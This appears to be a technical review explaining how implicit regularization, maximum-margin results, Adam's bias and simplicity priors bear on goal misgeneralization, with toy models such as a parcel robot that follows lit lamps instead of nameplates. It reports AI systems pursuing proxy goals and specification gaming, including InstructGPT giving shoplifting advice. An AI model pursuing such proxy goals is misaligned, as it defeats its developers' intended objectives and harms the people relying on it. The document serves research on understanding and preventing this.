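# What research on implicit regularization, flat minima and grokking predicts about the goals that trained models learn

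## Background: why training data do not settle which goal a model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the same examples equally well but can produce different outputs on inputs the examples leave out. A branch of deep learning research studies which of these settings training tends to find. Its best-known subjects are implicit regularization (the training procedure's tendency to favor some settings even without an explicit penalty on others), flat minima (settings that still fit the examples well after small changes to the weights) and grokking (a sudden improvement on new examples long after the network has fitted the training examples).

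When developers train an AI system to act in pursuit of some objective, the intended goal, they also want it to pursue that goal in situations unlike those in training. But a different objective, a proxy goal, may call for much the same behavior in training. If research on generalization can predict which solution training finds, it might also predict which of these two goals a model learns.

### How training works

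Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the examples. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares the loss to the height of a landscape and the weights to map coordinates. In total darkness one can still find a low point: put a ball on the ground, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. Gradient descent does this with arithmetic. At each step it changes every weight $\theta_i$ in the direction that lowers the loss $J$:

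$$\theta_i \rightarrow \theta_i - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The learning rate $\epsilon$ sets the length of the step. The process ends where the slopes are almost zero, at a local low point that may not be the lowest.

Most developers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. This randomness can affect what the network learns. Hanada imagines a set of dog and cat photographs in which several huskies stand in snow. The landscape may then contain a low point that corresponds to the misleading pattern "snow means dog". That low point disappears whenever a batch leaves out the husky photographs, so the weights can move away from it. But if every dog stood in snow and no cat did, the pattern would fit every batch and the low point would not disappear.

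The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how large general-purpose models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which gives it broad knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output or takes an action and receives a positive or negative score, called a reward. The reward may come from human judgments or, for mathematics and programming tasks with verifiable answers, from an automatic check. The model's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) notes that developers intend some of these stages specifically to shape the values a system will act on.

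### Why many networks fit the same data

Curve fitting is a simple example of the problem. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) fits a high-order polynomial to points that lie on a straight line. The line passes through every point, but so do many polynomials that bend between the points. To get the line, Wilson adds a penalty that grows with the order of each term, so that the fit uses higher-order terms only when the data require them. This penalty is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a training process prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. A neural network's inductive bias comes partly from explicit penalties like this one. The part that comes from the optimizer and from how the function depends on the weights is called implicit bias.

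In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that real networks can fit even random labels. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and replaced its labels with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but it scored 9.78% on new pictures, which is chance level. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training pictures and scored about 86% on new ones. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labeling of $n$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs per example.

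A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an architecture's capacity cannot by itself explain good generalization, and that an explanation must also draw on factors such as the size of the weights, the structure of the data or the bias of the algorithm. The review *Deep learning* (2021) offers the working hypothesis that the training algorithm selects among the models that fit the data perfectly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that any dataset can be fit by any number of classifiers that disagree on unseen cases, so every learning algorithm needs some inductive bias to choose among them.

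### When two goals fit the same training

Suppose a company trains a robot to carry parcels to desks. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the addressee's desk and 0 for reaching any other. By coincidence, the addressee's desk is always the only desk in the training office with a lit lamp. The robot's network has two inputs for each desk: $m$ is 1 if the nameplate matches the parcel, and $l$ is 1 if the lamp is on. The network predicts the reward at that desk as $a m + b l$, where $a$ and $b$ are its only weights, and the robot drives to the desk with the highest predicted reward.

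In training $m$ and $l$ are equal at every desk. At a wrong desk both are 0 and the prediction is correct whatever the weights are. At the right desk the prediction is $a + b$ and the reward is 1, so the loss is

$$J(a, b) = (a + b - 1)^2.$$

The loss is zero for every pair of weights that adds up to 1. With $a = 1, b = 0$, the robot follows nameplates, which is the intended goal, but with $a = 0, b = 1$ it follows lamps. More parcels of the same kind do not distinguish these two robots, because both have zero loss on all of them.

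Now the company moves the robot to an office where the lit lamps are on other people's desks. The named desk gets the prediction $a$ and a lit desk gets $b$, so the robot drives to the named desk if $a > b$ and to a lit desk if $b > a$. During training, the slope of the loss was the same for both weights, so gradient descent added the same amount to each and left the difference $a - b$ unchanged. If the weights start at $a = 0, b = 0.2$, they end at $a = 0.4, b = 0.6$, and the robot drives to a lit desk. If the two starting values are swapped, it drives to the named desk.

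The form of the input matters too. If both weights start at zero but a lit lamp enters the network as 2 instead of 1, the slope for $b$ is twice as steep, and training ends at $a = 0.2, b = 0.4$. In the new office the named desk scores 0.2 and the lit desk scores 0.8, so the robot follows the lamp even though the company rewarded the right thing on every delivery.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this situation formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, under every distribution of situations used in training, the same policies are optimal for both. In their example, developers train an AI system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say are both optimal policies. The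 two differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training is ambiguous in this way, and the training process may output any policy that is optimal in training, then it may output one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Because the second condition leaves inductive bias entirely open, the proof shows that the wrong goal is possible but not how likely it is.

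Training data can fail to settle which goal a model learns even when some of the data distinguish the proxy goal from the true one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Such situations never provide a training signal against the proxy. Other situations do, but they may be rare, and real training stops somewhat short of the best achievable reward. If a lamp is misplaced in 1% of the robot's training deliveries, a robot that always follows lamps loses at most 0.01 of average reward, so training that comes within 0.01 of the optimum could stop there. This result also shows only what can happen, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they do not model inductive bias.

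### Same-distribution generalization and distribution shift

Researchers use "generalization" in two senses. The first, same-distribution generalization, is performance on new examples from the same source as the training data. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of the subject, judges a classifier by this kind of performance, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. It assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and it measures the classifier's probability of mislabeling a further draw. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the shared distribution a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, and add that the debate over why deep networks generalize does not challenge this assumption. Most generalization research therefore measures test error on held-out examples of the same kind.

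Performance on held-out data from the training source does not settle how a model behaves under distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations seen in training and those met later, such as the move to the second office. The nameplate robot and the lamp robot would both score perfectly on held-out parcels from the first office. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this limit as a matter of definition, since training minimizes error on data from the original source and so leaves performance on data from another source undetermined. Questions about goals are nearly always about such shifts, because there is no need to distinguish two goals that agree in every situation.

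In practice, too, training data leave much of a model's behavior undetermined. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. For each task, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights. The models scored about equally well on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which each probe one particular aspect of behavior.

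D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from one in which the wrong rule fits the training data better than the intended rule. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. The marks may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, so a network that uses them can make fewer errors in training than one that uses only the skin. Training then favors the shortcut because it gives a lower loss. Inductive bias determines which rule the network learns only when the two rules have equal or nearly equal loss.

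### What goal misgeneralization is

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model trained with a correct signal competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. In one, a video-game agent was trained on levels with a coin always at the end, and in new levels it ran past the coin to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. One of its cases is Gopher, a language model prompted with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the model asked the user for the value of each. Given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before it answered, which is consistent with the rule "ask at least one question, then compute".

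A wrong reward is a separate problem from goal misgeneralization. If the company had rewarded its robot for reaching lit desks, a robot that followed lamps would have done what it was rewarded for. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming, in which the feedback itself is faulty. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is right on every training case but fits more than one goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that both can happen at once. It can also be hard to tell which has happened. For example, Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, which looks like a misgeneralized goal of being informative. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so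 the reward may have favored the advice.

Some failures in new situations are failures of competence rather than of goals. If the robot drove into walls in the second office, it would have lost its competence, and a wrong goal would not be needed to explain the failure. Shah and colleagues therefore count a failure as one of goals only if the model still has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal. This distinction is clear for an agent that navigates, but less clear for a classifier. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) gives the example of a system that learned to call tumors malignant when a ruler appeared in the photograph. One can describe it as competent at detecting rulers or as incompetent at detecting cancer.

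"Goal" here means a rule that predicts what a model will bring about in new situations. Shah and colleagues use the word in much the same way. Their behavioral definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or desire it, and whether models have goals in some richer sense is disputed. Langosco and colleagues use a statistical test of whether a model's observed actions are more probable if it optimizes some reward function than if it follows an arbitrary policy with no aim. If they are, and the intended reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. This approach does not always single out one goal. A robot that drives to lit lamps may equally be driving to the brightest object in the room, and only a further test with some other bright object would show the difference.

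### What a prediction about goals has to specify

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal or the misgeneralized one. They expect inductive biases to make one of the two much more likely, and suggest that understanding those biases better could make prediction possible. Langosco and colleagues offer a rough guess that a proxy has the advantage over the intended goal when it uses features that the inductive bias favors, or when it provides reward more often.

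Four lines of research might supply the missing understanding:

- Work on the implicit bias of gradient descent proves which of the solutions that fit the data the optimizer approaches.
- Work on sharpness measures how fast the loss rises when the trained weights change slightly, and tests whether flatter solutions do better on new examples.
- Work on double descent follows test error as models grow: it falls, rises near the size at which a model can just fit its data, and then falls again.
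- Work on grokking studies why test accuracy sometimes jumps long after training accuracy is near perfect.

All four lines of research began with questions about error on familiar kinds of data. To get a testable prediction about goals from any of them, researchers must use facts about the training to predict which of two rules that agree in training will govern behavior once they disagree. They must then put the model in a situation where the rules disagree and the prediction could turn out wrong. Brown and Young set the problem up this way. They use the sequence of tasks on which an agent trained to predict the probability of each choice it could make in an unfamiliar environment, and they score the prediction by its distance from the agent's actual choices. Probabilities suit the problem because D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can alter behavior after a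 distribution shift.

A statement that training prefers "simple" or "flat" solutions does not yet meet this standard, because it does not specify which of the two rules is simpler or flatter for the network in question. This is easy to work out for the parcel robot. With the stronger lamp signal, the smallest weights that fit the data are $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$, so a preference for small weights predicts a robot that follows lamps. For a large model, someone must first identify the two candidate rules and then work out how simple or flat each would be in that particular network.

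## Theorems about which solution gradient descent selects

For some simple models, mathematicians have proved which solution gradient descent will reach when many solutions fit the data. The easiest case is linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs and the loss is the squared error. If the model has more weights than there are examples, gradient descent starting from zero converges to the zero-loss solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

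Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a combination. Only one such combination fits the data. Any other fit adds to it a part at right angles to every training input, which increases the norm without changing any training output. Gradient descent therefore selects the fit with the smallest norm.

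This is why the parcel robot with the stronger lamp signal, whose weights started at zero, ended with the smallest weights that fit its data. If the weights do not start at zero, training does not change the part of them at right angles to the data, which is why the starting values determined the robot's behavior when both inputs had the same strength.

### The maximum-margin classifier

Classifiers usually train on a different loss. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1, the model computes a score $w \cdot x$, and the sign of the score is the predicted class. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x})$, approaches zero as the score grows with the correct sign, but never reaches it. The weights therefore grow forever, and the question is which direction they grow in.

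Soudry and colleagues answered this for data that are linearly separable, which means that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. They also assume a smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail (the logistic loss has one) and a small, fixed learning rate. From any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are then

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ such that } \ y_n\, w \cdot x_n \geq 1 \text{ for every example } n.$$

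The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$, so the weights approach the direction of $\hat{w}$. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The proof relies on the exponential tail of the loss. As the scores grow, examples far from the boundary have exponentially smaller gradients than the nearest ones, so eventually only the nearest examples move the weights.

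The direction converges very slowly. For almost all datasets, its distance from the final direction shrinks as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, while the loss shrinks as $1/t$. Halving the distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps. This rate applies to a fixed learning rate, and Soudry and colleagues report that normalized gradients achieve $\log t/\sqrt{t}$ instead. They also report that losses with much heavier tails do not lead to the maximum-margin classifier.

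The theorem helps explain why trained models generalize to new examples from the training distribution. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) considers data with more input dimensions than examples, so that infinitely many directions classify the training set correctly. Gradient descent converges to the one with the largest margin, and standard bounds guarantee that large-margin classifiers have low error on new examples from the same distribution. Those bounds don't apply after a distribution shift, when a large margin can be harmful, as a two-feature example shows.

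### A proxy three times as strong as the intended feature

Let every training input be $(y, 3y)$, where $y$ is the label, the first number is the intended feature and the second is the proxy. Both predict the label perfectly, but the proxy is three times as large. Every example gives the same condition, $w_1 + 3w_2 \geq 1$, and the smallest weights that meet it are $(0.1, 0.3)$.

If the proxy is flipped, the input becomes $(y, -3y)$ and the score is $0.1y - 0.9y = -0.8y$. This has the wrong sign, so the model follows the proxy. A million more examples of the original kind would leave the solution unchanged, because they would only repeat the same condition.

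For a proxy of strength $B$, the smallest weights are $(1, B)/(1 + B^2)$ and the score after the proxy flips is $y(1 - B^2)/(1 + B^2)$. The model follows the proxy whenever $B$ is greater than 1. "Strength" here means the size of the number that the model receives, not how reliable the feature is.

One training case in which the proxy disagrees with the label, with input $(y, -3y)$, imposes a second condition, $w_1 - 3w_2 \geq 1$. Adding the two conditions gives $w_1 \geq 1$, so the smallest solution is $(1, 0)$, which ignores the proxy. In the limit of infinite training, one such case is enough to produce this solution, however many cases agree.

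Real training stops earlier. To see how much this matters, let $p$ be the share of training cases in which the proxy agrees with the label, and use the exponential loss $e^{-y\, w \cdot x}$, which is easier to work with than the logistic loss. With $t$ as the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights change as

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = e^{-w_1}\left(p\, e^{-3w_2} + (1-p)\, e^{3w_2}\right), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 3 e^{-w_1}\left(p\, e^{-3w_2} - (1-p)\, e^{3w_2}\right).$$

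Starting at zero, the proxy weight $w_2$ quickly rises to $\frac{1}{6}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where its slope is zero, and stays there. The intended weight $w_1$ keeps growing, but only like $\log t$.

If one case in a hundred disagrees, the proxy weight settles at about 0.77. The model then misclassifies the disagreeing cases until $w_1$ passes 2.3, which takes about 4,400 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. If one case in a thousand disagrees, it takes about 48,000 steps.

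Even then, the proxy weight only becomes small relative to the intended weight; it does not shrink. Suppose the proxy's value rises from 3 to 30 after deployment. With one disagreeing case in a hundred, the model would keep following the flipped proxy until it had trained for almost five trillion steps.

### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers rely on a proxy even when the intended features fully determine the label and the training set includes cases where the proxy disagrees with it. To rule out the more obvious explanations, they studied tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the intended features also keep the same distribution after the shift, and the proxy takes only two values in training and is independent of the intended features given the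 label. They found two mechanisms, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

Statistical skew is the slow convergence in the example above. In the first steps, all examples have about the same loss, so they push on the weights about equally. The average push on the proxy weight is $(2p - 1)B$. With $B = 3$ and $p = 0.99$, that is 2.94, compared with 1 for the intended weight. The later gradients that could correct this are tiny. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the proxy's contribution to the score, relative to that of the intended features, falls only as $1/\ln t$, and more slowly the more often the proxy agrees with the label. Duplicating the examples where the proxy agrees with the label doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier, but it made the neural networks in their experiments rely more on the proxy.

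Geometric skew changes the maximum-margin classifier, so longer training does not remove it. It arises because the intended features are clearer in some examples than in others. On two standard image collections, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to separate the classes with a margin of 1 grows with the number of examples. They suspect this is because larger samples include rarer and harder cases. The few examples where the proxy and the intended features disagree therefore need a much smaller norm than the whole training set. The smallest-norm solution uses the proxy for most of the data and puts just enough weight on the intended features to classify those few examples correctly.

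The two-feature example shows this if we add a training case where the two features agree but the intended one is faint, with input $(0.2y, 3y)$. Without the proxy, this case would require $w_1 = 5$. With the proxy, the maximum-margin weights are about $(1.67, 0.22)$, which classify every training case correctly, including the one where the proxy disagrees. But if the proxy flips on the faint case, the score is $0.33y - 0.67y$, about $-0.33y$, and the model is wrong however long it trains.

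Nagarajan and colleagues bound the size of this effect. Let $\|w_{\min}\|$ be the norm needed to classify only the disagreeing cases by the intended features, and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ the norm needed for the whole training set. For a proxy with values 1 and −1, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies, roughly,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}} \;\leq\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\leq\; \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|} - 1.$$

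If the two norms are equal, the upper bound is zero. If the first norm is a hundredth of the second, the proxy weight is at least 0.8, and flipping the proxy reduces the margin, which may be only 1, by at least 1.6.

Training examples in which the proxy disagrees with the label can also fail to help, because the model memorizes them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with an intended feature of strength 1 that always matched the label, a proxy of strength 10 that matched it about 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. The model reached 100% training accuracy by using the noise features to memorize the roughly 100 examples in which the proxy was wrong. It scored below 40% on test data in which the proxy was usually wrong.

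The same thing happens in the two-feature example if we add a third feature that equals $5y$ in the single disagreeing case and zero in all others. The smallest weights are then about $(0.21, 0.26, 0.31)$. A new case with a flipped proxy lacks the third feature, so its score is $-0.57y$. Puli and colleagues traced the problem to the preference for large margins and designed losses that reward equal margins on all examples. In the original two-feature example with one disagreeing case, equal margins require $w_1 + 3w_2 = w_1 - 3w_2$, so the proxy weight $w_2$ must be zero.

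### What this predicts about goals

An agent such as the parcel robot acts on a weighted sum of features, so a theorem about its weights also applies to its goals. Such a theorem predicts that the agent will pursue the objective whose features are strong and easy to read, even if another objective fits the training data equally well. It also predicts that a few situations where the objectives disagree will shape the agent's goal more than a lot of data where they agree. But those situations should include some where the intended goal is hard to recognize, they should not be so unusual that the model can memorize them, and training has to continue long enough for them to affect the weights.

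Making this prediction requires a list of features and their strengths. That list exists for the robot because its designers chose its inputs. An AI system that judges code has no input labeled "correct" or "the engineer would approve". A deep network constructs such features during training, and their strengths change in the process. We cannot use the linear theorems to determine which would be stronger.

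### Networks that learn their own features

Part of the maximum-margin result carries over to deeper networks. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) reviews work on homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant $z$ multiplies the output by a power of $z$. Networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero) have this property if they have no bias terms. If gradient descent fits the training data well enough, the direction of the full weight vector approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. Many points may satisfy these conditions, and some of them may not have the largest margin. Soudry and colleagues write that it is generally unclear what a small weight norm implies about the function the network computes.

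Matrix factorization is one of the few cases in which researchers can study that function directly. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, and the model is a product of two or more matrices, which amounts to a neural network without activation functions. Soudry and colleagues describe a conjecture that gradient descent, with tiny steps and a start very close to zero, finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) reported a stronger tendency toward low rank than this conjecture implies. (The rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build the matrix.)

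Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then proved that for some of these problems, gradient descent drives every norm of the completed matrix toward infinity. A two-by-two matrix shows how low rank and small norm can conflict:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $x$ is the missing entry. Setting $x = 0$ gives a small norm. But the product of the two singular values is always 1, so as $x$ grows, one of them shrinks toward zero and the matrix approaches rank 1. According to the thesis *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), the norms grow with probability at least one half over the random starting weights, while the rank essentially falls toward its minimum. Predicting a model's goal by comparing only the norms of two candidate functions could therefore give the wrong answer.

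Other results concern the order in which a network learns. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), networks trained on a sum of waves fitted the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fast ones were larger. A partial explanation comes from an approximation in which the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The error then splits into separate patterns, and the size $\alpha_i$ of each shrinks at its own rate:

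$$\alpha_i(t) = \alpha_i(0)\, e^{-\mu_i t}.$$

Smooth patterns tend to have large values of $\mu_i$, though *Spectral methods* (2026) notes that the evidence for this covers only some architectures. For the two-feature example with squared loss, the formula gives rates of about 9.96 and 0.036 if one case in a hundred disagrees. The fast pattern is close to $(1, 3)$, a mixture that is mostly proxy. The model learns it about 280 times faster than the correction that would remove the proxy.

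It is harder to say which functions count as smooth for real tasks. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found in *Spectral Bias in Practice* that training changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer ReLU network with $d$ inputs that learns its own features, because stochastic gradient descent trains both layers. The intended rule is exclusive-or, meaning the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative by itself. The proxy is a third input that usually equals the label. They proved that if the share of cases where the proxy and the label disagree shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, the network's accuracy approaches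 100% on cases where the two agree and zero on cases where they disagree. This happens even with roughly as many examples as would be enough to teach the network the intended rule if the proxy were absent.

The proxy's weight grows exponentially at first. The agreeing cases then have large margins, so their gradients become too small for the network to learn the exclusive-or from them. In simulations with a larger share of disagreeing cases, the network later learned the intended rule and classified both groups correctly. But it used a separate set of neurons to do this, and the neurons that detected the proxy remained. Correct behavior on disagreeing cases in training is therefore not evidence that the network has lost the proxy.

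### Adam

Developers train most large language models with Adam or one of its variants rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. In linear classification, this leads toward a solution that minimizes the largest single weight instead of the Euclidean norm.

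With inputs $(y, 3y)$, that solution is $(0.25, 0.25)$. The score after a flip is $-0.5y$, so the model still follows the proxy, though less strongly. In other cases, changing the optimizer changes which features the model follows, even with the same data and model. Suppose the intended goal appears in three features of strength 1 and the proxy in one feature of strength 2. Gradient descent gives the weights $(1, 1, 1, 2)/7$ and a score of $-y/7$ after a flip, so the model follows the proxy. Adam sets every weight to $1/5$ and gives a score of $+y/5$, so the model follows the intended features.

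The result also depends on how long Adam runs. Adam's formula includes a small constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$ in PyTorch, that prevents division by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, the steps become proportional to the gradients again. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out the timing for learning rates that fall as $t^{-a}$, with $a$ between 1/3 and 1. The steps become proportional to the gradients after a number of iterations that grows only as a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, but the classifier gets measurably closer to the Euclidean solution only after a number that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. In the four-feature example, if $\epsilon$ is small enough, a model would first follow the intended features and then, after far more training, switch to the proxy.

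For deeper networks, there may be no fixed principle that determines which solution training selects. Gronich and Vardi studied deep linear networks trained by Adam with $\epsilon$ set to zero. They proved that when the learning rate is constant and the network has more than two layers, no convex measure of the weights, and so no squared norm, describes what Adam minimizes on every dataset. Large gradients early in training set the relative step sizes of the weights for the rest of the run, so the final direction depends on the starting point. If the learning rate falls fast enough, Adam's bias toward solutions with a small largest weight returns. To predict which rule such a network learns, someone who knew the strength of every feature would still need to know the learning-rate schedule and sometimes the starting weights.

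Adam may also be less biased toward simple rules. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, analyzed a two-layer network trained on data where the best decision boundary bends and uses two features. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary using one feature, while a simplified Adam without momentum learned a bent boundary using both. Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on several image and text benchmarks with misleading features. The proofs assume unlimited data and a simplified loss, so they do not establish what Adam does in a language model.

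### Attention and self-generated data

Theorems about transformers, the architecture of current language models, so far cover only small parts of them. The part most often studied is attention, which determines how much each position in a text draws on every other position. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves, under some technical assumptions, that gradient descent on a minimal attention model approaches a maximum-margin solution, in which attention goes entirely to the matching item. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes a similar tendency for training to concentrate attention on few positions, even when more spread-out attention would compute the same function. Neither result covers a full pretrained model, which begins fine-tuning with learned features instead of weights near zero.

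In reinforcement learning, the training data depend on the model. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) studies a simple case, a controller that learns to steer a linear system and is then tested from starting states not used in training. The controller extrapolates at least partly if the system carries it through every direction of the state space during training, and in some cases its extrapolation approaches perfect as the training episodes get longer. It does not extrapolate if the system carries it through too few different states. As in linear regression, training can correct the weights only in directions that the data contain.

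For an agent with a proxy goal, the share of cases where the proxy and the intended goal disagree therefore depends on which situations the agent reaches, and is no longer a fixed number $p$. An agent that already follows the proxy may rarely reach the situations that would correct it.

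## Theories that weigh fit against complexity: simplicity priors and singular learning theory

The theorems about gradient descent follow the weights step by step, which is feasible only for simple models. Another approach ignores the steps and measures how much of the space of possible weights implements each solution. It assumes that training is more likely to find a solution that takes up more of this space.

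### Volume as probability

The simplest case is guess and check, a training method that is far too slow for practical use. Draw all the weights at random, keep the network if it fits the training data, and otherwise draw again. Let the prior $P(f)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the function $f$. With training data $S$, guess and check produces $f$ with probability

$$P(f \mid S) = \begin{cases} P(f)/P(S) & \text{if } f \text{ fits } S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

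where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule, and $P(f \mid S)$ is the posterior.

The parcel robot with the stronger lamp signal fits the data when its weights lie on the line $a + 2b = 1$, and it follows lamps in the new office if $2b > a$. If both weights are drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, lamp followers make up about 63% of the probability along the line. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the figure is over 99.9%, which is close to the result of gradient descent from zero, which always produces a lamp follower.

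Another thousand ordinary deliveries would not change these percentages, because when two functions fit the data equally well, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities.

### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that the prior of a neural network strongly favors simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how strongly. They studied functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, which gives about $3 \times 10^{38}$ functions. They based their measure of a function's complexity, $K$, on how far a standard compression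 method can shorten its string.

One experiment drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and found that the probability $P(f)$ of getting a function $f$ with complexity $K$ fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, so the two effects nearly cancel. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, even though almost all functions are complex.

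Drawing the weights from a much wider bell curve weakened this bias. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex functions. Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias made far more errors on the other 64 inputs, while on very complex targets both did badly.

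The network with the stronger bias toward simplicity most often learned a function simpler than the target. If a proxy also fits the data and is simpler than the intended goal, the same bias tends to favor the proxy.

### Whether gradient descent samples from this prior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method developers use to train networks, finds the same functions as guess and check. They trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones a million times, starting from new random weights each time and stopping once it fitted all 10,000 training images. They then recorded how each network labeled 100 test images. There are about $10^{30}$ possible labelings, but a few tens of them made up 90% of the results.

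Guess and check would have taken far too long on this task, so Mingard and colleagues estimated its results with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of labelings made up 90% of the estimated probability. For the most common labelings, the estimate was usually within a factor of ten of the frequency under SGD. They concluded that the prior is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimizer and its settings make smaller differences.

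Actual guess and check has given a less favorable result. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes experiments by Peleg and Hein, with at most 32 training examples, in which guess and check produced networks that generalized worse than those trained with SGD. It also describes work by Yang and colleagues, who used a method from molecular simulation to estimate volumes on larger datasets. For many of the models they studied, networks in most of the low-loss volume generalized about as well as those trained with SGD, or better.

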